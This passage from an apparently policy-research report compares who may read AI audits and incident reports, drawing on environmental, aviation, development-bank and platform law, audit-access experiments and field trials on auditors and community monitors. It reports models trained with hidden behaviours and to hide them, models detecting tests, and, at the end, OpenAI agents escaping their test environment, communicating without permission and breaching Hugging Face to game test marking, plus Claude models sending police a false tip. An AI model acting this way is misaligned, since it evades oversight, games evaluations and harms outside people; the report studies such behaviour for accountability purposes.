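The July text would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still enforce consumer protection and civil rights law, protect children and set rules for their own AI purchases.

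Losing the state laws would matter more because the federal rules would not replace them at once. The preemption clause has no starting date, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days to set up incident reporting, and large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish frameworks and commission audits. In the meantime, a company might not have to report incidents to either California or the federal government. Khan had warned of this kind of gap in OpenAI's plan, under which Congress could remove state law quickly while the federal institutions took years to build.

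On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still not out. Even with a floor, a court would have to compare the state and federal laws provision by provision to decide which is more protective. California's law defines incidents more narrowly than the bill does and sets a longer deadline, but it protects whistleblowers.

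### Older regimes that sort outsiders by stake

Other fields have dealt with these questions for longer. The Aarhus Convention of 1998, an environmental treaty with parties mainly in Europe and Central Asia, addresses them most systematically, with a different test for each kind of access.

Anyone, regardless of citizenship or residence, may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason. Authorities can refuse on grounds such as commercial confidentiality or public security, but they must interpret these grounds narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. They cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. California's exemption for incident reports involves no weighing of the public interest in disclosure.

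Some members of the public also have a right to participate in decisions. For projects such as large power stations and chemical plants, authorities must give early notice to "the public concerned", meaning people who are affected or likely to be affected by the decision, or who have an interest in it. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements automatically qualify as part of this group. The authority must take due account of comments, though it may still approve the project. To challenge the decision in court, members of the public concerned must also show a sufficient interest or, in some countries, that a right has been impaired.

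So outsiders must meet a stricter test to get more power. Anyone can read without showing a stake, people who will probably be affected can take part, and those who sue must show a more definite stake. This is roughly how the all-affected principle works best in practice, and it avoids having to settle once and for all who is affected.

If there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, the Convention also requires authorities to immediately give the people who may be affected any information the authorities hold that could help them prevent or limit the harm. The hospitals in the earlier example would want this information, but California's 24-hour notice reaches them only if an official passes it on.

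The Aarhus Convention covers information that public authorities hold about the environment, and the United States is not a party. Residents near a European data centre could use it to obtain official figures on noise, but not an audit of the model running there.

In air accident investigations, access goes to states rather than individuals and depends on each state's connection to the accident. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) standards for these investigations. The state where the accident happened normally leads. The states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and propose questions for witnesses. A state whose citizens died or were seriously injured may also appoint an expert with fewer rights, who can visit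 the scene, follow the investigation's progress, see factual information that the investigators have approved for release, and receive the final report.

An affected state therefore gets a place in the investigation, while the states responsible for the aircraft, which have technical knowledge of it, get access to the evidence. Victims' families depend on their government to act for them. Even an affected state's limited right would be an improvement for the patient in Ghana, whose government has no equivalent claim when an AI model made abroad injures its citizens. Annex 13 works partly because a crash has a known location and an identifiable aircraft. States can notify ICAO that their practice differs from the standard.

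The World Bank is built on delegation, but in 1993 it created an Inspection Panel that takes requests from people the Bank affects. A group of people in a borrowing country can ask the Panel to investigate if they believe the Bank broke its own policies and that this has harmed them or is likely to. A single person cannot file a request on their own behalf. If the Bank's board approves an investigation, the Panel can examine the Bank's records and question its staff. The Panel reports to the board, which decides what to do, and the requesters learn the outcome.

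The villagers file the complaint, the Panel investigates, and the board decides. This is a good model of representation in that affected people start the process themselves and the Panel must address what they raise. But they cannot choose or remove the Panel's members, and they can do little if the board rejects a finding. The Panel also judges projects against the Bank's own policies, so a harmful project that followed every rule would pass.

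Researchers' clearest legal right of access comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once a national regulator has vetted researchers who study systemic risks, the platform must give them unpublished data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and promise to publish their results free of charge. A platform may ask for changes to a data request if access would expose trade secrets or create a serious security weakness, but it must propose an alternative.

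Applicants qualify through competence, independence and a public purpose, whether or not they are affected themselves. They must publish their findings, so people who could never have read the data also benefit from it. The frontier AI laws give no comparable access to independent researchers, who have to rely on published documents or a company's goodwill unless someone appoints them as auditors or official experts.

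### Who receives what

The table compares the AI laws with the older regimes. "Bill" means the July text of the FRONTIER Act, and a dash means that none of these texts gives the audience a special right. Every audience also has the same access as the general public.

| Audience | Being informed | Submitting reports | Inspecting | Questioning | Deciding or sanctioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | SB 53: frameworks; bill: redacted audits; Aarhus: environmental information | SB 53; bill; AI Act: complaints | – | – | – |
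| Businesses that build on a model | AI Act: documentation | AI Act: complaints to the AI Office | – | – | – |
| People harmed or at risk | Aarhus: emergency warnings | World Bank: requests for investigation | Only through the World Bank's Panel | Aarhus: comments on projects | Aarhus: court challenges |
| Researchers and scientific experts | – | AI Act: alerts from the scientific panel | AI Act: experts whom the Commission appoints; Digital Services Act: platform data | – | – |
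| Auditors and verifiers | – | Bill: referral within 72 hours | Illinois, from 2028; bill: unredacted records | Bill: company must respond to verifiers | – |
| State attorneys general | Bill: incident and audit reports | – | – | Bill: requests to review redactions | SB 53, California's only; RAISE, New York's only; bill: lawsuits |
| Regulators | SB 53, RAISE, AI Act and bill: incident reports | – | AI Act: model evaluations; bill: full verifier reports | AI Act: information requests | AI Act: fines, withdrawal; bill: suspension |
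| Foreign governments | Annex 13: progress and final report; AI Act: by agreement only | – | Annex 13: visits to the scene | – | – |

Every entry in the row for people harmed or at risk comes from an environmental treaty or a development bank. The AI laws treat these people as members of the public, who may submit reports and read redacted documents. These laws give affected communities no standing as groups, and only the EU allows sharing with foreign regulators.

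Differences in political leverage explain some of this. Business customers and developers can lobby, and state officials can refuse to give up their powers, as the fight over preemption shows. The future victims of a hospital attack can't lobby because they don't know who they are. But legislators' habit of having a public official act for everybody explains at least as much, and that is a defensible choice for reading dangerous test results.

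The choice is harder to defend when it comes to notifying people who are injured. An injured person can still sue a developer under ordinary law, and a court could order the company to hand over records that no public records law would cover. But to sue, she has to know that a model was involved and who developed it, and neither California's law nor the federal bill requires anyone to tell her.

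## Controlled experiments on auditors, access and community monitors

An auditor with a legal right to inspect a developer may still miss a hidden fault or fail to report it honestly. Researchers have run experiments on both problems. Computer scientists have planted faults in AI models and measured how often auditors with different kinds of access find them. Economists and political scientists have changed who monitors factories, road builders and clinics in randomly chosen places, and compared those places with others where nothing changed.

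### Outputs and internals

Software testers have long distinguished between seeing what a system produces and seeing how it works. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied the distinction to AI and described four main kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some inner workings, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words.
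- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets auditors retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors who see only outputs will miss serious faults. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor may never type the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour. Auditors with white-box access can retrain a model slightly to find out whether its safety training conceals a dangerous ability, which someone who stole the weights could uncover in the same way.

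In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues called the claim unsubstantiated, but their paper was mainly a review of techniques and did not measure how much an audit improves when the auditor can inspect the system's internals.

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a game in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective. Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not. This supports Casper's argument, but the outcome of a contest between a few teams can depend on their skill. The successful team had both weights and training data, so the result also does not show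 which of them it needed.

A much larger experiment gave white-box access less support. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

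With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text without the usual chat format. A model may reveal things this way that it conceals when replying as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internals did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one set of easier models, but a tool that altered the model's internal calculations to make it more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%.

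Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes failed to use the right evidence even when a tool had found it. This may be partly because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than the best of late 2026. A skilled human team might learn more from the model's internals. Still, the result suggests that white-box access is of little use to someone who cannot interpret what it reveals. The success rates also overstate how well an outside critic would do, because wrong guesses were not penalized. A critic who published ten accusations against a company, only one of them true, would soon lose credibility.

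A model's written reasoning can also help auditors who cannot see its internals. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited models with planted biases. Its black-box audits succeeded more often on models whose reasoning openly used the bias (correlation 0.79). A developer that shows users only the final answer probably withholds some of the most useful evidence.

### Exchanging access for queries

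In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho asked whether auditors who cannot look inside a model could compensate by using more queries or computing power.

1. Choose something an auditor would want to detect or measure, and a score for how well the auditor does it.
2. Train a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, using examples where the researchers know the right answer.
3. Limit how far into the model the probe can see (ℓ), how many queries it gets (n) and how many parameters it has (p), which stands for computing power.
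4. Repeat this for every combination, and record the best score as P(ℓ, n, p).
5. Connect the combinations with equal scores. If little access and many queries give the same P as a lot of access and few queries, then queries can replace access.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the model's confidence in the answer. Further levels added hidden layers (the intermediate stages of the model's calculation), starting with the one closest to the answer.

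Goyal, Cen and Ho applied the method to three audit tasks. The fairness task used 1,650 small models built for the purpose, and the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The manipulation task used 1,500 small models. The probe had to detect when a developer answered the auditor's question about one case with the model's answer to a similar case that had the opposite result. In the third task, the probe had to detect lies from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were asked whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive.

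For manipulation and lies, the score is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For fairness, the score is the average error in the estimated gap, so lower is better.

| Task | With answers only | Seeing further into the model | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
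| Fairness | Quite accurate with 100 queries and a large probe | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulation | 0.50 | Adds about 0.19 on average | Help up to about 100 per model | Adds almost nothing |
| Lies | 0.78–0.91, depending on the model | Adds 0.08–0.21 | Add 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

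Access to a model's internals adds little to a fairness audit because the gap between groups can be measured from the model's answers. The main difficulty is sampling error. If the model answers yes or no and an auditor splits n independent queries evenly between two groups, the standard error of the gap is at most about 1/√n, which is 0.10 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000.

In the manipulation task, a probe that saw only the answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it had, because the developer's false answer was plausible. Access to the hidden layer closest to the input helped even when the probe already had the other layers, perhaps because that layer keeps details of the question that later layers lose.

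In lie detection, extra transcripts could partly replace access to a model's hidden layers. On average, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a score of 0.90, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. A company that refuses to share hidden layers could therefore make up most of the difference by giving auditors many more transcripts. Each layer after the first added 0.01 or less, so auditors would gain little from access to all of them. How well transcripts replaced hidden layers varied between models, and for one of them, Mistral, they could do so fully.

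These scores are probably optimistic, because the main plots report the best of 64 runs on the test examples, and a real auditor would not know in advance which run to trust. The probe was also trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on. When Goyal, Cen and Ho tried it on other kinds, such as a model that denies knowing something when a user states a harmful purpose, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, the probe did no better than guessing on two of the models. Adding transcripts often lowered the scores slightly, plausibly because the probe learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. Auditors looking for a new kind of deception should expect scores closer to these lower ones.

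### What users of the public product can establish

People who can only use the public product are well placed to measure unequal treatment. A civil rights group could send a screening model thousands of job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare rejection rates for men and women. It would not need the company's help, but the company could limit its queries or close its account.

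Ordinary users can also notice problems that experts do not think to test for. In 2022 Michelle Lam and colleagues gave 17 people without technical training a tool for auditing a widely used model that detects toxic comments. They found problems that formal audits had already identified and others that those audits had underreported, such as the model missing veiled forms of hate. The study did not test whether their findings made a company change anything.

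Users learn much less from a model's refusals than from getting it to write working attack code. Suppose an outsider asks the hacking model from the earlier example to attack a hospital server, and it refuses. The model may lack the ability, or a filter in front of it may have blocked the request. The difference matters to the hospital because thieves who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box auditors cannot study such filters separately from the model.

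Even evaluators whom companies invite in often have only black-box access and get days rather than weeks for their tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). The paper proposes three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. The top level might suit a model whose abilities have jumped, or one whose release depends on the evaluation.

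The 35.5% success rate in *AuditBench* is probably the better guide to what the public can discover, and even that may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues let the agent set the models' background instructions, which an ordinary chat product may not allow. Users of such a product also normally cannot switch off the chat format, as the tool that scored 58.0% did.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

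Better access does not help the public if an auditor has reasons not to report what it finds. The best experimental evidence on this comes from Gujarat, India, where factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory chose the firm, paid it and received its report.

The state had strong formal safeguards. It recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. This was generally less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had presumably not taken them.

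Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to try a different system for two years. The sample was 473 plants, of which 233 were in the treatment group, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supports impact evaluations. For that group, the experiment changed four things:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
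- Auditors received a flat fee from a central fund, which covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, with a 20% chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, as measured by these checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement was not only due to selecting more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. An honest report could expose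 those plants to the regulator's harshest penalties, which it reserved for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, though they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. The trial therefore supports taking the choice of auditor and the payment away from the audited company in combination with repeat checks, but it doesn't show that central payment alone would work.

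Gujarat's old safeguards resemble parts of the FRONTIER Act, which would let developers choose among licensed verifiers and let the government revoke licences. Similar powers did not produce honest audits in Gujarat, though the state may rarely have used them. Duflo and colleagues also cite research comparing two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. An AI evaluator with only a few possible clients has a lot of business at stake with each one, whether it works from outside or is embedded in the developer.

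### Government auditors and villagers

The people who use a service could monitor it themselves, since they benefit most when it works. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared this approach with government audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with public money.

Olken told a random selection of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the normal chance was about 4%. Some villages, chosen in a separate random draw, received 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where project officials accounted for the money. Some of these villages also received anonymous comment forms. To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate for each road with the village's reported spending. On average, about 24% of the money was missing.

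Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from 27.7% to 19.2%, though one way of analysing the road costs gives a smaller drop that could be due to chance. The invitations increased attendance by about 40%, and villagers returned about 140 completed comment forms per meeting. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points in the villages with invitations or forms, a drop that could also be due to chance.

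The average hides two successes. Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Villagers seem to have known more about the materials than the wages, so the difference was probably due to motive. A worker at a meeting could demand his own pay, but everybody shared the benefit of thicker gravel, so each person could leave it to somebody else to complain.

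The comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed them out, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads did. The heads apparently favoured people who liked the project, since the forms they gave out came back with more positive comments. A developer that chooses which users to consult could get similarly flattering results without falsifying anything.

Government audits had weaknesses too. Auditors found at least one problem in 90% of villages, but mostly missing paperwork, which was rarely enough to prosecute anyone. They read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and the audits seemed to work best where the village head would soon face re-election. So villagers who achieved little as monitors may still have mattered as the audience for the auditors' findings. Project officials also gave their relatives more paid jobs in audited villages than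 in others, and the auditors did not check hiring. A developer that knows exactly which risks an audit covers could likewise neglect the others.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

A trial in Uganda gave much more encouraging results for community monitoring. In *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009), local organisations ran two rounds of village meetings to help communities hold their clinics to account. A year later, the communities were monitoring the clinics more, and child deaths had fallen. According to VoxDev's *Does bottom-up accountability work?*, the trial covered 50 clinics, and a follow-up study found that the benefits lasted four years.

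Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, modelled a larger trial on it. The trial covered 187 clinics, which received either the full programme or nothing, and followed 7,288 households. The programme gave patients and staff a report card on their clinic, helped them draw up plans, and brought them together to agree on improvements.

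After 20 months, patients were putting no more pressure on the clinics than before, and child deaths had not fallen overall. The quality of care did improve slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations. For example, clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs. Since patients hadn't increased their monitoring, the staff seem to have responded directly to the programme. The improvement was nearly twice as large where local government officials attended the meetings. Raffler and colleagues caution that the officials' attendance was not randomly assigned, but unlike patients, officials could discipline the staff.

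The two trials' results may differ because Ugandan clinics were much worse at the time of the first one, which left more room for improvement. In the later trial, child deaths did fall in the areas where they had been most common. The programme also reached few people directly, and fewer than one household in five had heard of the meetings. In addition, a report card told patients that their clinic was doing badly but not whether the staff were lazy or the government had failed to send supplies, a difficulty that would be familiar to users of AI products.

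### From factories and clinics to AI companies

In both the AI experiments and the field trials, information achieved little unless somebody could use it. The agent in *AuditBench* ignored good evidence from its own tools, and Ugandan patients did not act on their report cards. Monitors did better when the organisation they were monitoring could not control their work, as when Gujarat assigned auditors at random and when schools distributed comment forms. Ordinary people were most useful when they had a personal stake in the problem, such as unpaid wages. This supports asking injured people what happened to them, but not expecting them to supervise a developer's whole safety programme.

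It is uncertain how far the field results apply to AI companies. The Gujarat researchers could check an auditor by measuring the same chimney again, and Olken could check a road by digging into it. Nobody has an equally reliable way to find out what an AI model would do in every situation. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests, which would catch invented results but not a fault that both had missed. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring a chimney or a road.

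There are also too few frontier developers to divide into two groups, as researchers did with 473 factories in Gujarat, so a similar trial would have to randomise something smaller, such as which models or test results are checked a second time. Gujarat's audits were so bad that almost any honest check would have improved them. Evaluators who spend months on a frontier model and publish under their own names probably have less room for improvement, although developers have far more money at stake in the results than a dye factory does.

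Community monitoring may transfer to AI least well of these methods. Indonesian villagers could inspect a road by walking along it, and Ugandan patients could see that their clinic had no drugs. But a patient injured through an AI model may not know that it was involved.

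## Surveys of practice, experts and the public

People who don't know that an AI model affected them cannot ask its developer for anything, so for now their involvement depends mostly on whether companies seek them out. Surveys suggest that companies rarely do, even when the people building a system know whom it affects.

### Whom developers involve

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 people who build AI systems commercially. Most questions were about one specific system the respondent had worked on, which made it harder to answer with general good intentions. While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved any such people in its development. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%.

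Both percentages in each pair are shares of the whole sample. About 42 respondents thought their system affected non-users, and about 14 had involved non-users. So at least two thirds of those who saw an effect on non-users had not involved any, even if all 14 were among the 42. By the same arithmetic, at least six in seven of those who saw an effect on the public had not involved the public. The respondents had just named these groups as affected, so not knowing who was affected cannot explain the omission.

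Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. But with only about 14 positive answers for non-users and five for the public, the tests could have missed a fairly large difference.

Among outsiders, developers most often involved typical end-users (58%), followed by domain experts (23%). The development team (44%), senior executives (35%) or the legal team (35%) usually decided whom to involve, and only 14% of respondents mentioned anyone responsible for ethics. Mitchell, Agle and Wood's salience model would predict roughly this pattern, since users bring in revenue and lawyers help the company avoid lawsuits.

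Kallina and colleagues compared these answers with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including the OECD and Amnesty International. The table lists the benefits these organisations expected from involving outsiders, each beside the closest figure from the survey.

| Expected benefit | Organisations that expected it | Closest survey figure | Kallina and colleagues' estimate of what current practice contributes |
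|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing power over decisions | 26 | 11% wanted to give agency to the people affected | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs | Medium, for commercially important groups |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | 52% wanted to understand stakeholders' concerns | Medium, for commercially important groups |
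| Public understanding and trust | 16 | 14% wanted to increase public trust | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | 5% used any method that involved the public | Low |

Fewer organisations mentioned scrutiny than any other benefit, although it is the one most closely related to access to audits and incident reports. Much of the guidance is about giving people a voice in designing a system, so a company could follow it carefully and still not show anyone its test results.

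When companies did involve outsiders, it was mostly for testing. Respondents showed outsiders a prototype (42%) or watched them try to use the product (41%), in both cases after the company had decided what the system was for. Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten of the respondents, and none described choosing a system's objectives with its users or the people it would affect. Eight of the ten said that outsiders' input could conflict with the company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and described management's attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

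Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the rest through social media. Most were men in Britain. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who already cared about it, and the true figures may be even lower.

The sample covered many industries, and frontier developers may behave differently. Involving affected people is harder for them in one respect, because a general-purpose model reaches most of the people it affects through other companies' products, whereas a company that builds a hospital booking system can at least contact the hospital. Kallina and colleagues list how a software supplier can involve communities with which it has no contact as an open research question.

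### What frontier developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on how much they disclose about their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, gave IBM 95 points out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by the leading developers, scored in the middle. The models included OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, all since superseded, so the scores describe company practice from about a year ago.

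The way the researchers collect information affects the scores. For the first edition, in October 2023, they searched the internet. For the second, they asked developers for reports, and the mean score rose by 21 points to 58, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2024). Developers disclosed enough new information in those reports to satisfy 17 more indicators on average, so most of the rise probably came from asking them. CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the 13 companies submitted reports in 2025. The researchers had to write the other six themselves, including those on Anthropic and xAI. Outsiders with no legal powers therefore obtained a good deal of information by asking, but only from companies willing to answer.

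Companies that sell to other businesses are considerably more open. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four business suppliers averaged about five times as many points as the other nine companies on the section about how a company makes its model. A likely reason is that a corporate customer can refuse to buy until it gets an answer, whereas someone using a free chatbot has little bargaining power.

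The index has less on the information people need to work out whether a model affects them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* lists four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and the effects on society. A patient or a hospital would care about the last two. Companies may not know much about the effects, but they do have usage logs.

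A transparency score also measures only what is public. A company could publish very little yet give an outside evaluator excellent access, or publish a long report that no outsider has checked. Companies publish especially little about safety testing. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, found that companies rely heavily on internal evaluations, which they update using user logs and the results of attempts to break the model, but rarely share these evaluations or let outsiders scrutinise them. The study recommends that companies publish at least a high-level description of their methods, which would be a modest concession.

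Access to the models themselves is also uneven. Earlier research reviewed in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. People from the Global South are consistently under-represented among those who evaluate AI's social impact. This affects the quality of the tests as well as their fairness, because safeguards may work differently in different languages and settings, as UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, notes in its account of talks among an international network of government institutes. For example, a Ghanaian patient who uses a model in Twi learns little about its refusals from an audit conducted only in English.

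### What experts want

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent safety assessments before a model's release would be effective. Third-party audits were among the study's eight priority measures, chosen by how often experts put them in their top ten and how strongly they agreed that they would work.

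The question was whether audits reduce risk. Someone could answer yes and still think that only a regulator should read the results, or that the company should publish them in full. The 25-point range does suggest that experts trust auditors more with some risks than with others.

Companies now say they accept outside inspection too. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reported. Evaluators had already set out their own terms, including full editorial control, in AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Since there is so much agreement that someone should inspect, the remaining disputes are about who picks the inspector and who gets to read the findings.

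The Delphi method was designed for disputes like these, which one-off surveys explore poorly. Organisers put the same questions to a panel of experts several times and show them a summary of their answers between rounds, so that they can change their minds without giving way to a forceful colleague in a meeting. Some Delphi studies aim for consensus, while a "policy Delphi" tries to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them.

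Evals-Consensus is the most direct attempt to agree on how to report AI tests. According to the newsletter AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), it began in early 2026 with a preregistered protocol. It sought participants from policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and people could nominate themselves. By June, after a Delphi process and a public consultation, it had published guidance on how evaluators should construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. Individuals and organisations around the world signed an accompanying statement, according to *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

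Agreement of this kind is useful to anyone comparing different evaluators' reports, but it is weaker evidence about who should have access to them. People who volunteer for a project on shared standards presumably favour them, and those who sign a statement have chosen to agree with it. Participants can also agree on what a good report contains while disagreeing about who should receive it. ISED thinks some variation in disclosure is unavoidable, since developers, private evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers have different positions and interests. For example, a government tester may have promised secrecy in return for early access to a model, while an academic usually needs to publish.

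*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a two-round European policy Delphi, asked experts about the public's part in governing AI. The study invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions in 2024, and 29 took part. The first round drew 22 responses and the second 19, which implies that only 12 people answered both. The panel considered greater citizen participation desirable but less probable and less feasible. Industry supplied two respondents in the first round and one in the second, too few to show whether companies, which would have to let citizens in, agree.

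Expert panels are more reliable on factual questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger Delphi study with 272 experts, covers who is vulnerable to AI's risks and who is responsible for dealing with them. Experts may well know better than most people which groups a failure would hurt, and that knowledge would help anyone trying to apply the all-affected principle. Whether being vulnerable entitles a person to see an audit is a moral question, on which machine learning experts have no special authority.

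### What the public could be asked

None of these studies asked the public what it wants. Opinion polls can, but the answers depend heavily on which kind of access the question mentions. Someone who says yes to "Should independent experts test AI models before release?" supports inspection by other people, while "Should a company have to tell you if its model contributed to your injury?" is about being informed. "Government oversight" could mean reading reports, ordering tests or banning a product, so a poll finding 80% support for it would not show which of these respondents had in mind.

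Respondents can also agree easily when a question mentions no drawbacks. People might readily agree that companies should publish their safety tests, but hesitate if the question added that criminals could learn from them. Both answers would be sincere, but the second is a better guide to what people would accept in a law, because a law has to account for that risk.

Many people have never thought about audits of AI companies, and pollsters can accidentally hide this by leaving out people who answer "don't know". In an invented example, 45% of a sample favour publishing audits, 15% oppose it and 40% don't know. Leaving out the last group would put support at 75%, which is accurate for people with an opinion but not for the country as a whole.

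Online polls also miss people who do not use the internet. If 80% of online respondents favour a rule and 10% of the population is offline, support in the whole population could be between 72% and 82%. In a country where 40% are offline, it could be between 48% and 88%, so the poll would not establish that a majority agreed. Pollsters can give more weight to groups they reached too rarely, such as old or poor people, but this assumes that poor people who are offline think like poor people who are online. Interviewing by telephone or in person helps but costs more. Missing offline people matters more for AI than for most subjects, because an automated system can refuse them welfare, or a cyberattack can cancel their operation, even if they have never gone online.

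Citizens' panels deal with the lack of knowledge by briefing people chosen by lottery, letting them question specialists and asking for their recommendations after several days of discussion. Their conclusions show what ordinary people might think if they had time to study the matter, which is more useful to know about audits than their first reaction. But those conclusions depend heavily on the briefing. A developer that runs the exercise can also choose the questions and ignore the answers, as Cohen and Suzor complained of company consultations.

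Neither method can establish who has a justified claim. In the earlier example of the hacking model, 10 million users with little at stake outvoted the patients, and a poll of the same people would produce the same majority. A lack of public interest would not weaken the patients' claim either, since few patients would know there was anything to ask for. A poll can show a legislature that a rule would be popular, or reveal that people want something companies do not provide.

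A lottery also tends to miss small groups. The 500,000 patients in the example are one in 16,000 of the world's 8 billion people, so a worldwide panel of 1,000 people chosen entirely at random would have about a 6% chance of including even one of them. The panel would represent the public fairly, but it would probably have to discuss the patients without any of them present. Organisers who want to hear from the people with the most to lose have to recruit them directly.

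## Cases of incident investigation and notice to those harmed

The people an AI model has harmed have the strongest claim to an account of what happened. They can be identified without a lottery, but only if someone notices the harm and works out which model caused it. Two cases from 2026 show how hard it can be to do both. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and in one case had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

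### The breach of Hugging Face

During internal tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment, communicated with one another without permission and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They were apparently trying to learn how the test's automatic marking worked so that they could trick it.

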